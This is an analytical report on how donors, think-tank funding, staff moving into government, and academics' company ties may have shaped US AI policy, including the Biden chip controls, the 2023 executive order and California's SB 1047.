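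The OpenAI Foundation could become a much bigger funder than either company. It planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web. The foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI accounts for most of its wealth, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, so it is close to the extreme case in the illustration. It also controls OpenAI. A policy institute that relied on the foundation's grants would have a far more direct conflict over OpenAI than any Coefficient Giving grantee has over Anthropic.

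The cumulative donor list in CSET's funding policy includes Apple, the data company Scale AI and a safety fund run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt gave between $100,000 and $1 million in 2025. CSET also runs a paid-supporter programme, CSET Forum, which invites companies and others to engage "more deeply with our experts and research". This is an ordinary way to raise funds, but it also sells a little of the access that makes think tanks useful to companies. University researchers also take company money, often through grants that do not appear on any institute's donor list.

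### Dependence without a changed conclusion

A payment record can show who paid, how much and when. Together with the recipient's total income, it shows how much the recipient depends on the money. CSET depended financially on Open Philanthropy in 2021, whereas the American Enterprise Institute does not depend on OpenAI's grant in 2026. Showing that the money changed a conclusion would also require knowing what the same researchers would have written without it.

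A list of successful grants can't settle Elmore's complaint about PauseAI, because it doesn't show why her group was rejected. Coefficient Giving might have wanted to protect Anthropic, or it might have thought that campaigning for a pause would fail or backfire, a view Open Philanthropy could have held in 2017, before Anthropic existed. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the rejected applications, preferably including some from groups that were equally hostile to Anthropic but used methods the funder liked.

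Some evidence suggests that donors do not simply buy an institute's conclusions. In 2025 CSET's research on the Chinese military informed congressional oversight of advanced chip exports to China, according to its annual report, even though the chip maker Nvidia was a donor. But Nvidia gave less than $15,000 that year, so this is weak evidence of how CSET would treat a donor it depended on, and Google's gift would be a better test.

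Dated changes in funding are more informative than a single list of funders. If an institute became gentler towards a company soon after the company started paying it, and similar institutes without the money did not, that would be evidence of influence. An email in which a donor asked for changes, or a draft that lost a critical passage before a funding renewal, would be stronger evidence. CSET's shift away from Open Philanthropy money is hard to use as such a comparison because Toner became its head in the same year, 2025, and the centre reviewed its strategy. Anyone can compare what it wrote about Anthropic and Google before and after 2025, but a change in tone could have come from her, the new plan or the new donors.

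## Employment records: staff moving between institutes, government and AI companies

Several researchers from institutes that Open Philanthropy funded later worked in the White House, federal agencies or Congress. Critics say this gave donors a place inside government. Job records help test that claim because they are dated, and because an agency that borrows someone from a university or nonprofit must put the terms in writing.

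### How an IPA assignment works

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) allows a federal agency to borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits. Under the terms in the Office of Personnel Management's guide, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, an assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it for two more. The person must already have worked for the home employer for at least 90 days, and the agreement should guarantee them the same job or a similar one when they return. If they leave the home employer, the assignment ends immediately.

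Cusick (2006), then director of the Office of Government Ethics, explained in *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* that nearly all borrowed staff come "on detail". They stay on the home employer's staff, but the main federal ethics laws treat them as government employees.

The agency and the home employer negotiate who pays the salary. If the agency reimburses a university for a researcher's full salary, taxpayers cover the cost, even though the university still issues the payslip. If the agency reimburses nothing, the university pays, and in effect its donors may too. Federal law normally forbids officials to accept an outside salary for government work, but the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) makes an exception for home employers. So a report that a think tank "paid" an official is hard to interpret without knowing whether the government reimbursed the think tank.

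A criminal statute also bars borrowed staff from working on matters that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or their home employer's, unless the agency grants a waiver. Cusick gives the example of a university employee supervising a federal research project, who can't recommend her own university for further work she thinks the project needs. University staff on full leave may work on general rules that affect their university only as one of many.

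The statute covers the employer, but Cusick's list of forbidden interests does not include the employer's donors. A Georgetown researcher working on chip policy would have to consider the policy's effect on Georgetown's finances, but not on a company in which a Georgetown donor had invested. Someone could therefore comply fully with the statute and still have an apparent conflict of interest.

Outsiders also have trouble finding out who these people are. Agencies don't need the Office of Personnel Management to approve an assignment, and since 1997 they have not had to send it the agreements. The Government Accountability Office found in 2022 that the personnel office did not know how often the government used the programme. Some borrowed staff with loosely defined duties don't have to file public financial disclosures either. The programme is routine, and the National Science Foundation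 alone requested funding for 1,630 such positions in its 2025 budget. But nobody has a reliable count of the people working on AI policy under the IPA.

### The Horizon fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service started in 2022 with seed money from Open Philanthropy. It recruits people with technical knowledge, trains them in policy and helps them find full-time posts in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy described its purpose as closing the gap between lawmakers and a technology moving faster than they could follow. The institute says fellows get one or two years of funding and earn from $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year, depending on experience. By early 2026 it had placed more than 80 people and was training another 35 for that year, its largest group so far.

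In October 2023, Bordelon's Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon, an organization Open Philanthropy had "effectively created". Current and former fellows were working at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, both important for AI law. Others were at RAND and CSET. Critics cited in the article feared that the network was diverting Congress from rules that would restrict AI companies immediately.

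Some of those critics thought the companies stood to gain. Open Philanthropy's allies favoured licences for the most powerful models, and the AI researcher Deborah Raji objected that these would entrench a few large companies. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules aimed at frontier models would burden rich companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller ones. He also said that Horizon was a separate organisation and denied that Open Philanthropy had any say in choosing, training or placing its fellows. According to The New American, a conservative magazine, Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, an arrangement meant to last until they could set up their own legal entity.

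Fortune (2023) said that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" is too strong, since Bordelon found some of the placements on Horizon's own website. He also had good reason to describe Horizon and Open Philanthropy as close, because Horizon was a young nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had paid to start, and being legally separate did not make it independent.

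The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It found two who had worked on limiting exports of advanced technology, a cause many effective altruists support. One was at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other at the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. Both received offers to stay in government after their fellowships.

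The Washington Examiner also pointed to Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. While his office was hosting a Horizon fellow, it worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office on letters about the chip maker Nvidia's dealings with China. In 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill, so the fellow's role is unknown. Many Republicans with no Horizon fellow also wanted tighter limits on China.

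Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the newspaper that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. But the fellows are not on loan from AI companies, and Horizon says it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and lets the host direct their work. A person close to Horizon said some fellows doubted both effective altruism and export controls, and a few have published essays against apocalyptic views of AI.

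Stretton's underlying concern is still reasonable. An overworked congressional office given a free full-time specialist will probably ask that person to write the first draft of anything about AI. The senator can reject the draft, but most of the specialists available applied to a programme with roots in one movement. Horizon could influence policy through its choice of fellows, without telling them what to write.

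### Matheny, Buchanan and the White House

Jason Matheny, founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), joined the White House in March 2021 and led its policy on technology and national security before taking over RAND in July 2022, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) on Congress's website. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, April 2026) cites documents that the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) to hire Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, and asked him to help write the administration's AI policies.

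Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. Open Philanthropy had supplied nearly all of CSET's money, but according to these documents, taxpayers paid for Buchanan's work in the White House, which weakens the most serious version of the accusation.

The newspaper added that Moskovitz first invested in Anthropic around the time the two men entered government, and that Buchanan later worked on chip export limits that Anthropic supported. Buchanan replied that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He said he had taken leave from a Georgetown professorship, the kind of arrangement the law is for, and that President Trump had also used the law to hire AI experts.

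His reply deals with legality and the chain of command, and nothing in the documents contradicts it, but it does not fully answer the concern about recruitment. Matheny filled a government job with someone from the centre he had founded. He may have chosen Buchanan as one of the few scholars who knew both AI and national security, which is also why Matheny would have wanted him at CSET. A wider search might have produced the same name, but the published account does not mention one. The Washington Examiner itself cautioned that the men's ties to CSET did not mean its donors had dictated their opinions, because donors often support people who already agree with them.

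### Did Anthropic's interests shape the chip controls?

Buchanan's best-known work in government was on the Biden administration's limits on chip exports, and Semafor called him one of their key architects. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. In January 2025 it added a much broader rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world. The Trump administration rescinded the second rule that May but kept controls on China. The newspaper reports that Anthropic urged the new administration to keep the controls and that the administration rescinded them, without distinguishing between the two rules.

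If Anthropic or its investors had captured the policy, the officials' views should have changed after the investment, or the rules should have suited Anthropic unusually well. If Open Philanthropy and Matheny had instead selected officials who already held these views, the officials' earlier writing should contain the same arguments.

In 2020 Buchanan published *The AI Triad*, a CSET paper that described modern AI as the product of computing power, data and algorithms and examined what each meant for national security. If computing power is one of only three ingredients, then whoever controls the supply of chips can limit everyone else's AI. Saif Khan, a colleague at CSET, argued more specifically in the same period that the United States and its allies should keep advanced chip-making equipment from China, so that China would continue to depend on democracies for its best chips. Anthropic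 was founded in 2021, so its interests can't have inspired these arguments.

The 2022 policy differed from Khan's plan, which relied on China continuing to buy foreign chips, whereas the government stopped sales of the most advanced ones. That difference is the first place to look for outside influence, but Anthropic is an unlikely source because in October 2022 it was a small company that had not yet released a product. Concern about China's armed forces is enough to explain the difference, and the first Trump administration had already cut off much of the chip supply of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

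Anthropic had a commercial reason to favor the result, since controls slow its Chinese competitors. But they help every American AI developer in the same way, so Moskovitz's stake gave him no benefit that investors in OpenAI or Google lacked. The industry was not unanimous, either. OpenAI's Sam Altman has argued that American companies are not currently short of advanced chips, which weakens one reason for restricting chip exports.

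Tarun Chhabra's career fits the critics' theory better than Buchanan's, because he moved from an institute to government and then to an AI company. He was a senior fellow at CSET before he became the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and in that job he also worked on the chip controls. He later went to Anthropic to lead its national security policy. Like Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move from Anthropic's trust to its management, this raises the question of whether the hope of a future job affected earlier decisions. But Chhabra joined Anthropic after the Biden administration ended, and in 2022 the company was not an obvious place for an official to seek a future job.

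Selection therefore explains the chip controls much better than capture. Open Philanthropy paid for a centre whose researchers studied chips as a strategic tool, and some of them were available when a president wanted to use chips that way. The money probably did matter, because it gave a small group time to work out the details before anyone in power needed them. That is real influence on policy, but it came from Open Philanthropy's early judgement about which subjects were important, and there is no sign that it served Anthropic.

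### RAND and the 2023 executive order

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks on AI. Section 4 required companies developing the most powerful models to report their work and safety tests to the government, and owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters. Within weeks, Politico reported that RAND had helped write the order.

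VentureBeat noted that Matheny and Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had worked together at the White House science office and the National Security Council before joining RAND in 2022. According to Politico, Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts for the executive order and were particularly involved in Section 4. Shortly before Biden signed the order, Matheny told a staff meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" expected the following week.

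RAND has described its part more modestly. A spokesperson first said that it had offered initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025 RAND told Fox News, for the article *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI*, that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order but that its researchers had provided technical expertise when policymakers asked. These statements are compatible with Politico's report if Alstott's team did the drafting and Matheny stayed out of it. They leave open how much of RAND's language survived into the final text. For RAND's influence to be large, "substantial" would have to mean that much of it did.

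Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who opposed the order, wrote that it contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023. The match is striking, but the hearing took place only six weeks before the signing, when the White House must have been well into drafting. Alstott might have given the White House his ideas and then repeated them to the Senate, or he might have recommended things he knew were coming or ideas that many specialists shared by then. Distinguishing these possibilities would require comparing his recommendations with successive White House drafts, not just the final order.

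In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), Bordelon described a recording of an internal RAND meeting where staff raised concerns about the organisation's work on AI. He said it was not unusual for former officials to advise the White House from a think tank, but he was more concerned about their link to an ideological movement whose ideas were popular at the top AI companies. He argued that Open Philanthropy's money was hard to refuse and had a "chilling effect" on people in Washington who doubted AI's catastrophic risks, so that think tanks "across the board" repeated one another.

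A chilling effect would be important if it existed, but it would be hard to document because people who keep quiet do not publish. Bordelon had interviewed people who said they felt it. However, the order is a poor example of an echo chamber. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in CSET's database of AI policies, lists privacy, algorithmic discrimination and job disruption among the order's subjects. People who put present harms first had asked for action on all of these. RAND had the most influence on the section about powerful models, which was closest to its expertise, and this did not displace the other subjects.

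Whatever RAND contributed, it did not last long in law. President Trump revoked the order in the first days of his second term.

RAND's work on the order soon complicated its relations with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that sets technical standards. Under the order, NIST had to build a new AI Safety Institute with few staff. On December 14, 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, from both parties, complained to NIST about its plan to fund outside AI safety research without a competition. According to the news report *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, NIST told committee staff on November 2 that it intended to give grants to two outside groups, but did not mention the plan at a public session on November 17 or at a briefing of congressional staff on December 11.

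The letter named neither group. Two unnamed people, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, identified one of the groups as RAND. RAND did not respond to questions about the partnership, and NIST said it was exploring a competitive process and had not made a decision. The lawmakers also objected to the quality of some AI safety research, citing a RAND report on biological risks that had not gone through academic peer review.

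These were good questions, regardless of anyone's views about effective altruism. An organisation that helps write an order and is then paid to carry it out has a financial interest in what the order requires, whether or not its advice was sound. An open competition would have let other researchers bid and, if RAND had won, made its selection much easier to defend. NIST's answer suggests that the committee's pressure had some effect.

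### Senator Cruz's letters

The following summer, Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote about staffing to the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce and Transportation departments and the National Science Foundation, as Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported. In the letter to the foundation, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he wrote that agencies had met the order's first deadlines while hiring only 150 people for AI work. He inferred that others had done the rest of the work, and suspected they were borrowed staff with outside salaries. He asked for the names, duties and written agreements of everyone on such an assignment.

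The request for records was sensible, since the GAO had already found that nobody was keeping count. Cruz went much further, concluding that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside, but his main examples were two rich individuals, Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. He also described borrowed staff as free to the agencies, which is sometimes true but was not true of Buchanan. Existing civil servants could have done much of the work on the order, a possibility he mentions in his letter.

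Schmidt also funded government staff, but they worked on a different part of AI policy. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, recounts how Schmidt's philanthropic organisation indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff, chief of staff of the White House science office, while he worked there, and made similar arrangements for others. Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies. Cruz complained that this office had an aggressive agenda on algorithmic discrimination, the kind of present harm that critics accused Moskovitz's network of ignoring. The same way of paying staff therefore supported two rather different programmes, so it doesn't reveal a donor's aims.

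In September 2024 Cruz wrote to Matheny about RAND's part in the order. His letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) contains clear mistakes. He described Matheny as a current trustee of Anthropic, nine months after Matheny had stepped down, and called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, although most of its money came from Facebook shares. He also linked the order to a much older dispute over what he considered government censorship of social media. He was right on some points, including that Tasha McCauley, who had helped to remove Altman from OpenAI, held an adjunct post at RAND. His first request was for a detailed account of RAND's work on the order. A full public answer would settle most of what remains uncertain about RAND's role.

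### The same route under Trump

People outside effective altruism and the Democratic Party also move between think tanks, government and AI companies. Dean Ball wrote about AI as a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute at George Mason University, before he joined the Trump White House in 2025. He was a main author of its AI Action Plan, which favoured faster development and fewer rules. He left the White House that summer for another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that Ball would lead a new team called Strategic Futures (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). The team studies the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs, and how AI companies and governments should deal with each other.

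Ball's path closely resembles Chhabra's, though their politics and companies differ, and the same standard should apply to both. Ball had published his views before he entered government, so it is reasonable to think the White House chose him for them. Nearly a year passed between his leaving government and OpenAI's announcement, which makes a promised reward less likely. OpenAI still gained someone who knows how the administration thinks and already has its officials' trust.

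OpenAI has recruited from both parties since then. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reported three hires that September for the company's work with state governments. Jessica Schumer, the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, had been chief of staff of President Obama's economic council. Caulder Harvill-Childs had worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House and for Meta. Thomas MacLellan had worked at the National Governors Association. None came from a think tank, which suggests that for some jobs a company values political connections more than research.

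Many former officials never join a company. Pirate Wires, a technology publication critical of Biden's approach, looked up 35 of his former AI staff and found that most of the senior ones had gone to universities and think tanks, with a smaller number in the AI industry. They have stayed close enough to policy to return under a future president. Institutes employ these staff while their party is out of power, so the institutes' donors have some influence over who will be available when it returns.

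Some of Trump's officials had a more direct interest in the industry. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and later a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers (PCAST). The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, complained in *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) that only one of the council's first 13 appointees was a scientist. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks still had hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI. He denied using his office for profit, and the White House had given him ethics waivers.

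A waiver makes it legal for an official to work on matters in which he has a financial interest, but it does not remove the interest. By the usual tests, Sacks had a more serious conflict than Buchanan, because an official who owns part of a company can profit from that stake. Buchanan's link to Anthropic was that a donor to his employer owned shares in the company, and he could not profit from those shares.

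### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of what AI systems were becoming. Sacks blamed the company for a wave of state AI bills that he said was hurting start-ups.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later. He said that the company agreed with the administration on much of its AI policy, had praised the AI Action Plan and would prefer one national standard to many state laws. He said start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no commercial sense. He added that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

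The exemption is Amodei's strongest point, because Sacks's theory requires a law that small competitors can't afford to follow, and this one did not apply to them. His argument about customers is weaker, because some start-ups train their own frontier models and compete with Anthropic. Anthropic could profit from start-ups that build apps on Claude while hoping that these competitors failed. The law could also have helped Anthropic against its larger rivals, because Anthropic already published a safety policy, and a duty to publish one would mean less extra work for it than for a company that had none. This advantage is fairly small, and a legislature might reasonably want to reward a company for doing early what it would like every company to do.

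Sacks's investments and Anthropic's revenue mean that neither Sacks nor Amodei was a neutral judge, though they do not make either man wrong. Sacks also inferred a strategy from Anthropic's support for rules that might benefit it. Clark's essay could have been both sincere and useful to the company, and public statements alone rarely show which mattered more to the writer.

### From dates to motives

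The dates in career records, like those in appointment records, can rule out some theories. Matheny, for example, had left the White House before the first major controls on China. Career records also show who had access to policymakers. Alstott knew the people drafting the executive order because he had recently worked with them, and a stranger with equally good ideas would have found it harder to be heard.

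Employment records rarely contain instructions. The papers on Buchanan's hiring are contracts and payment terms, so the absence of instructions in them proves little. A reporter would do better to file Freedom of Information requests for the drafts of Section 4, or for messages between the White House and RAND, than to make another chart of who used to work together.

Motive is even harder to establish, though people sometimes state it. In 2017 Matheny told a conference of effective altruists that there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit within government positions" for them, and that even fairly junior officials could have great influence. An unnamed former defence official told Fox News that Matheny had since deliberately carried out this plan by placing people who shared his fears about AI. RAND replied that he believes good policy needs a wide range of views and simply wants to encourage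 talented young people to enter public service.

Matheny's public speech, given two years before CSET opened, is good evidence that he wanted people who shared his values to work in government. Free-market institutes, trade unions and churches also encourage their members to take government jobs. The speech does not show that he hired anyone for their beliefs over a better candidate, or that a donor asked him to. Finding that out would require the list of people he considered for Buchanan's job and turned down.

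## Audits of academics' company ties and the dispute over California's AI bills

An audit counts the company ties of everyone in a department, conference or journal, whereas career records mostly cover people who have already attracted attention. These counts matter for policy because legislators often consult professors in the belief that they are independent. When California considered an AI safety bill in 2024, supporters and opponents both relied on well-known experts, and each side's experts faced criticism over their business interests.

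### How many professors have company ties

In an early audit of this kind, *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) examined the company ties of the 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They relied on what the professors had published about themselves, such as CVs and personal websites. For each professor, they checked whether any of 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had ever given the person a grant or award, paid for part of their graduate or postdoctoral work, or employed them, even as a consultant or intern. They coded each answer as yes, no or unknown.

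| Professors | Direct funding, among those with known records | Direct funding, among all | Any tie, among those with known records | Any tie, among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science (267) | 52% | 29% | 84% | 47% |
| Working on AI (135) | 58% | 36% | 88% | 56% |
| With a paper on AI ethics (49) | 58% | 39% | 97% | 65% |

The 97% figure covers only the 33 ethics researchers whose records were clear enough to code, 32 of whom had ties, and leaves out 16 others. A single grant listed on a website was enough to code someone as having ties, but coding someone as having none required a fairly complete CV. People with ties were therefore easier to classify, which pushes the percentages up. The 65% figure is safer to use, as a minimum.

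Abdalla and Abdalla worried that companies were using grants to shape research on AI ethics in particular. But 58% of ethics researchers had received direct funding, the same share as among AI researchers in general, so companies may have been paying for AI research of every kind. The coding also treated a summer internship twenty years ago the same as a large current grant. Mohamed Abdalla disclosed that he had once been an intern at Google, so he would have counted as having company ties.

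The paper's name refers to Project Whitecoat, in which the tobacco company Philip Morris secretly looked for scientists who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke. Abdalla and Abdalla used the history of tobacco to identify four things an industry can gain by paying for research: it can look responsible, sway universities' decisions, steer scientists towards convenient questions, and find academics who already sympathise with it.

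The comparison between technology and tobacco companies is weakest on intent. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal documents, which show that the people awarding their research money, usually lawyers, refused to fund proposals that accepted nicotine is addictive. Nobody has similar documents about technology companies' university grants, and Abdalla and Abdalla said they could not prove that the companies meant to influence academia. Their closest evidence was leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone", but those scientists were its own employees. They also conceded that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that four elite universities can't represent all of academia.

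They kept the tobacco comparison partly because their first readers had been defensive, and a "negative gut reaction" to tobacco made people think harder about conflicts of interest. That reason is candid but not very good, because a comparison chosen for its emotional effect can also lead readers to assume bad intent, which the audit could not show.

### How control of data and money shapes the evidence

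Companies can affect research without giving grants. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argued that technology companies have an unusual advantage over other industries because they own most of the data that would show whether their products do harm. They compared this to a world in which only oil companies could see how fossil fuels affect the climate.

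Most of their examples come from social media. Meta, the owner of Facebook, once gave outside academics data that left out nearly half of the users with known political preferences. Researchers discovered the gap only after they had produced several papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues saw no sign that Meta had done this on purpose, but the academics had no other data to check Meta's against.

Control over a study's design can matter as much. When Meta and a group of academics studied the 2020 US election, leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The chance of seeing a difference that large if leaving had no effect was 1.5%, below the usual cutoff of 5%. But the researchers had tested many outcomes, which made it more likely that one would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the figure rose to 7.6%, and they reported no significant effect.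 The correction is good practice, but the complaint is that Meta used a cutoff of 10% in a different study, of Facebook's benefits for well-being. A company that tests harms more strictly than benefits will find mostly benefits, even if it falsifies nothing.

Companies' grants can also influence research through selection, as donations to think tanks can. A company funds scientists whose methods already tend to produce results it likes, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call "industrial selection". Those scientists then publish more, win promotion and end up reviewing other people's work.

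Disclosure is supposed to let readers take company ties into account. Bak-Coleman and colleagues noted that Meta's website names more than a thousand people who have received its awards or fellowships, yet they found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged the company's funding. The gap suggests that some ties go undisclosed, but it compares people with publications. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) provides stronger evidence because the ties were checked by hand for each paper. Half of the papers had discernible ties to industry, and one in five disclosed any. When editors' and reviewers' ties were also counted, only about one paper in five had probably been independent of industry from start to finish. It is unclear whether company ties made these scientists prominent or their prominence attracted the companies.

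AI researchers also depend on companies for models. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) examined a random sample of 100 papers from a large 2022 conference on language processing. Of these, 87 built on an already trained model, and companies had produced nearly all such models. A professor who has never accepted a company's money may still need its models to work. Aitken and colleagues said explicitly that this reliance was not proof of capture.

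Abdalla and Abdalla wanted to require financial independence of anyone who studies technology's effects on society, and suggested moving AI ethics out of computer science departments. Bak-Coleman and colleagues rejected a complete separation from companies, since some data is available only to people who work with them. They wanted journals to check disclosures and retract papers whose authors had hidden a conflict of interest. If even the minimum figures from the four universities are typical, requiring financial independence would be hard in AI because it would exclude most of the people who understand the subject.

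### SB 1047 and Fei-Fei Li

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered the largest AI models, those that cost more than $100 million to train (Fortune, 2024). The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have required a developer, before training a model, to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* also lists requirements for annual audits and for reporting safety incidents within 72 hours. The version debated that July would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm" (Fortune, 2024).

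Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose image database helped start the current AI boom, opposed the bill in Fortune. Nine days later, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, called it "positive and reasonable" in the same magazine (2024).

Li (2024) argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* that developers cannot foresee every misuse of a model and would become too cautious if the law held them liable. She called the shutdown requirement a "kill switch". She thought programmers would hesitate to build on free, openly shared models, which students and university researchers depend on, if someone could later switch them off. She also objected that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. She accepted that universities' own models fell below the bill's threshold, but said they would cross it if public investment grew as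 much as she hoped.

Neither the article nor the note about its author mentioned World Labs, the AI start-up Li had co-founded and was running. According to Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li*, World Labs raised $230 million in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz and two other investment firms. Andreessen Horowitz was among the bill's loudest opponents, and *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) credited it with "a winning crusade" against the bill.

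Li's university post mattered because politicians relied on it. Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to veto the bill, and that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it. Lovely, in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, pointed out that the members' letter and Pelosi's statement both prominently cited Li's article without mentioning her company. Pelosi described Li as "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher".

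How much Li stood to gain is less clear. The bill would have applied to World Labs only if the company spent more than 40% of the $230 million on training one model, so the direct threat to it in 2024 was small, though it could have grown with the company. Her largest investors had a much wider interest in the bill, and she benefited from staying on good terms with them. But she had already been pressing President Biden for public investment in university research, so she did not invent her concern for academics to oppose the bill.

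The Verge had reported Li's tie to Andreessen Horowitz on July 17, almost three weeks before her article, but not everyone following the debate knew about it. Gary Marcus responded to Li about the bill's contents in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*. When a reader linked to The Verge's story under one of Marcus's posts, someone replied that they had not known about her interest. A one-sentence disclosure at the foot of her article would have been enough. Li could hardly have divested without leaving her own company, and asking her to stay out of the debate would have deprived legislators of a well-informed critic.

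### Dan Hendrycks and his stake in Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks, on the other side of the dispute, runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk. The center's lobbying arm had helped draft SB 1047 and was one of the bill's official sponsors. Hendrycks also co-founded Gray Swan, the security start-up where Zico Kolter had a role before joining OpenAI's board. Gray Swan launched publicly on July 16, 2024. Three days later, Pirate Wires (2024) reported that the company's tools seemed well suited to supply the audit data the bill would require, which could have let Hendrycks profit from a law he had helped write.

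The charge was serious because people who draft a law have more influence over it than people who comment on it. An adviser can widen a definition or add a testing requirement, and outsiders may never learn who suggested it. The charge also depended on an assumption about Gray Swan's business. On July 25 Gray Swan (2024) replied that it was not an auditing company and would not become one, that it took no position on SB 1047, and that it would not design products to meet the bill's audit rules. Start-ups can change their plans, so that promise alone would have done little to answer the charge.

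According to the same statement, Hendrycks was giving up his whole stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and would stay on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, put the stake at about $20 million and blamed "trolls" for the accusation. Any figure for a company that had launched nine days earlier is a rough guess. Still, giving up the stake was a costly signal, in the terms of the paper Helen Toner co-wrote at CSET, because someone promoting the bill to get rich from Gray Swan would have kept the shares.

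Divestment removed Hendrycks's future gain but could not undo any influence the stake had already had on the drafting. The simplest way to check for such influence would be to compare the audit clauses in successive versions of the bill with what Gray Swan sold. Divestment also left his institutional ties in place. Pirate Wires noted that his centre had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, and he had been advising Elon Musk's company xAI on safety since 2023. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, reported that xAI paid him $1 a year and that Scale AI, which labels data for AI developers, was to pay him $12, with no shares in either. Salaries that small could not sway anyone, though access to Musk might. But xAI builds large models and would probably have had to obey SB 1047, so it is hard to see how that tie would have inclined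 him towards the bill.

### The call for evidence-based policy

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August. On September 24, while Newsom was considering it, 17 academics issued *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a statement on how governments should approach AI. They did not explicitly oppose the bill, but they cited the debate over it as a sign that researchers lacked a shared body of evidence. They wrote that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence for the risks it addresses. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, calling it too broad.

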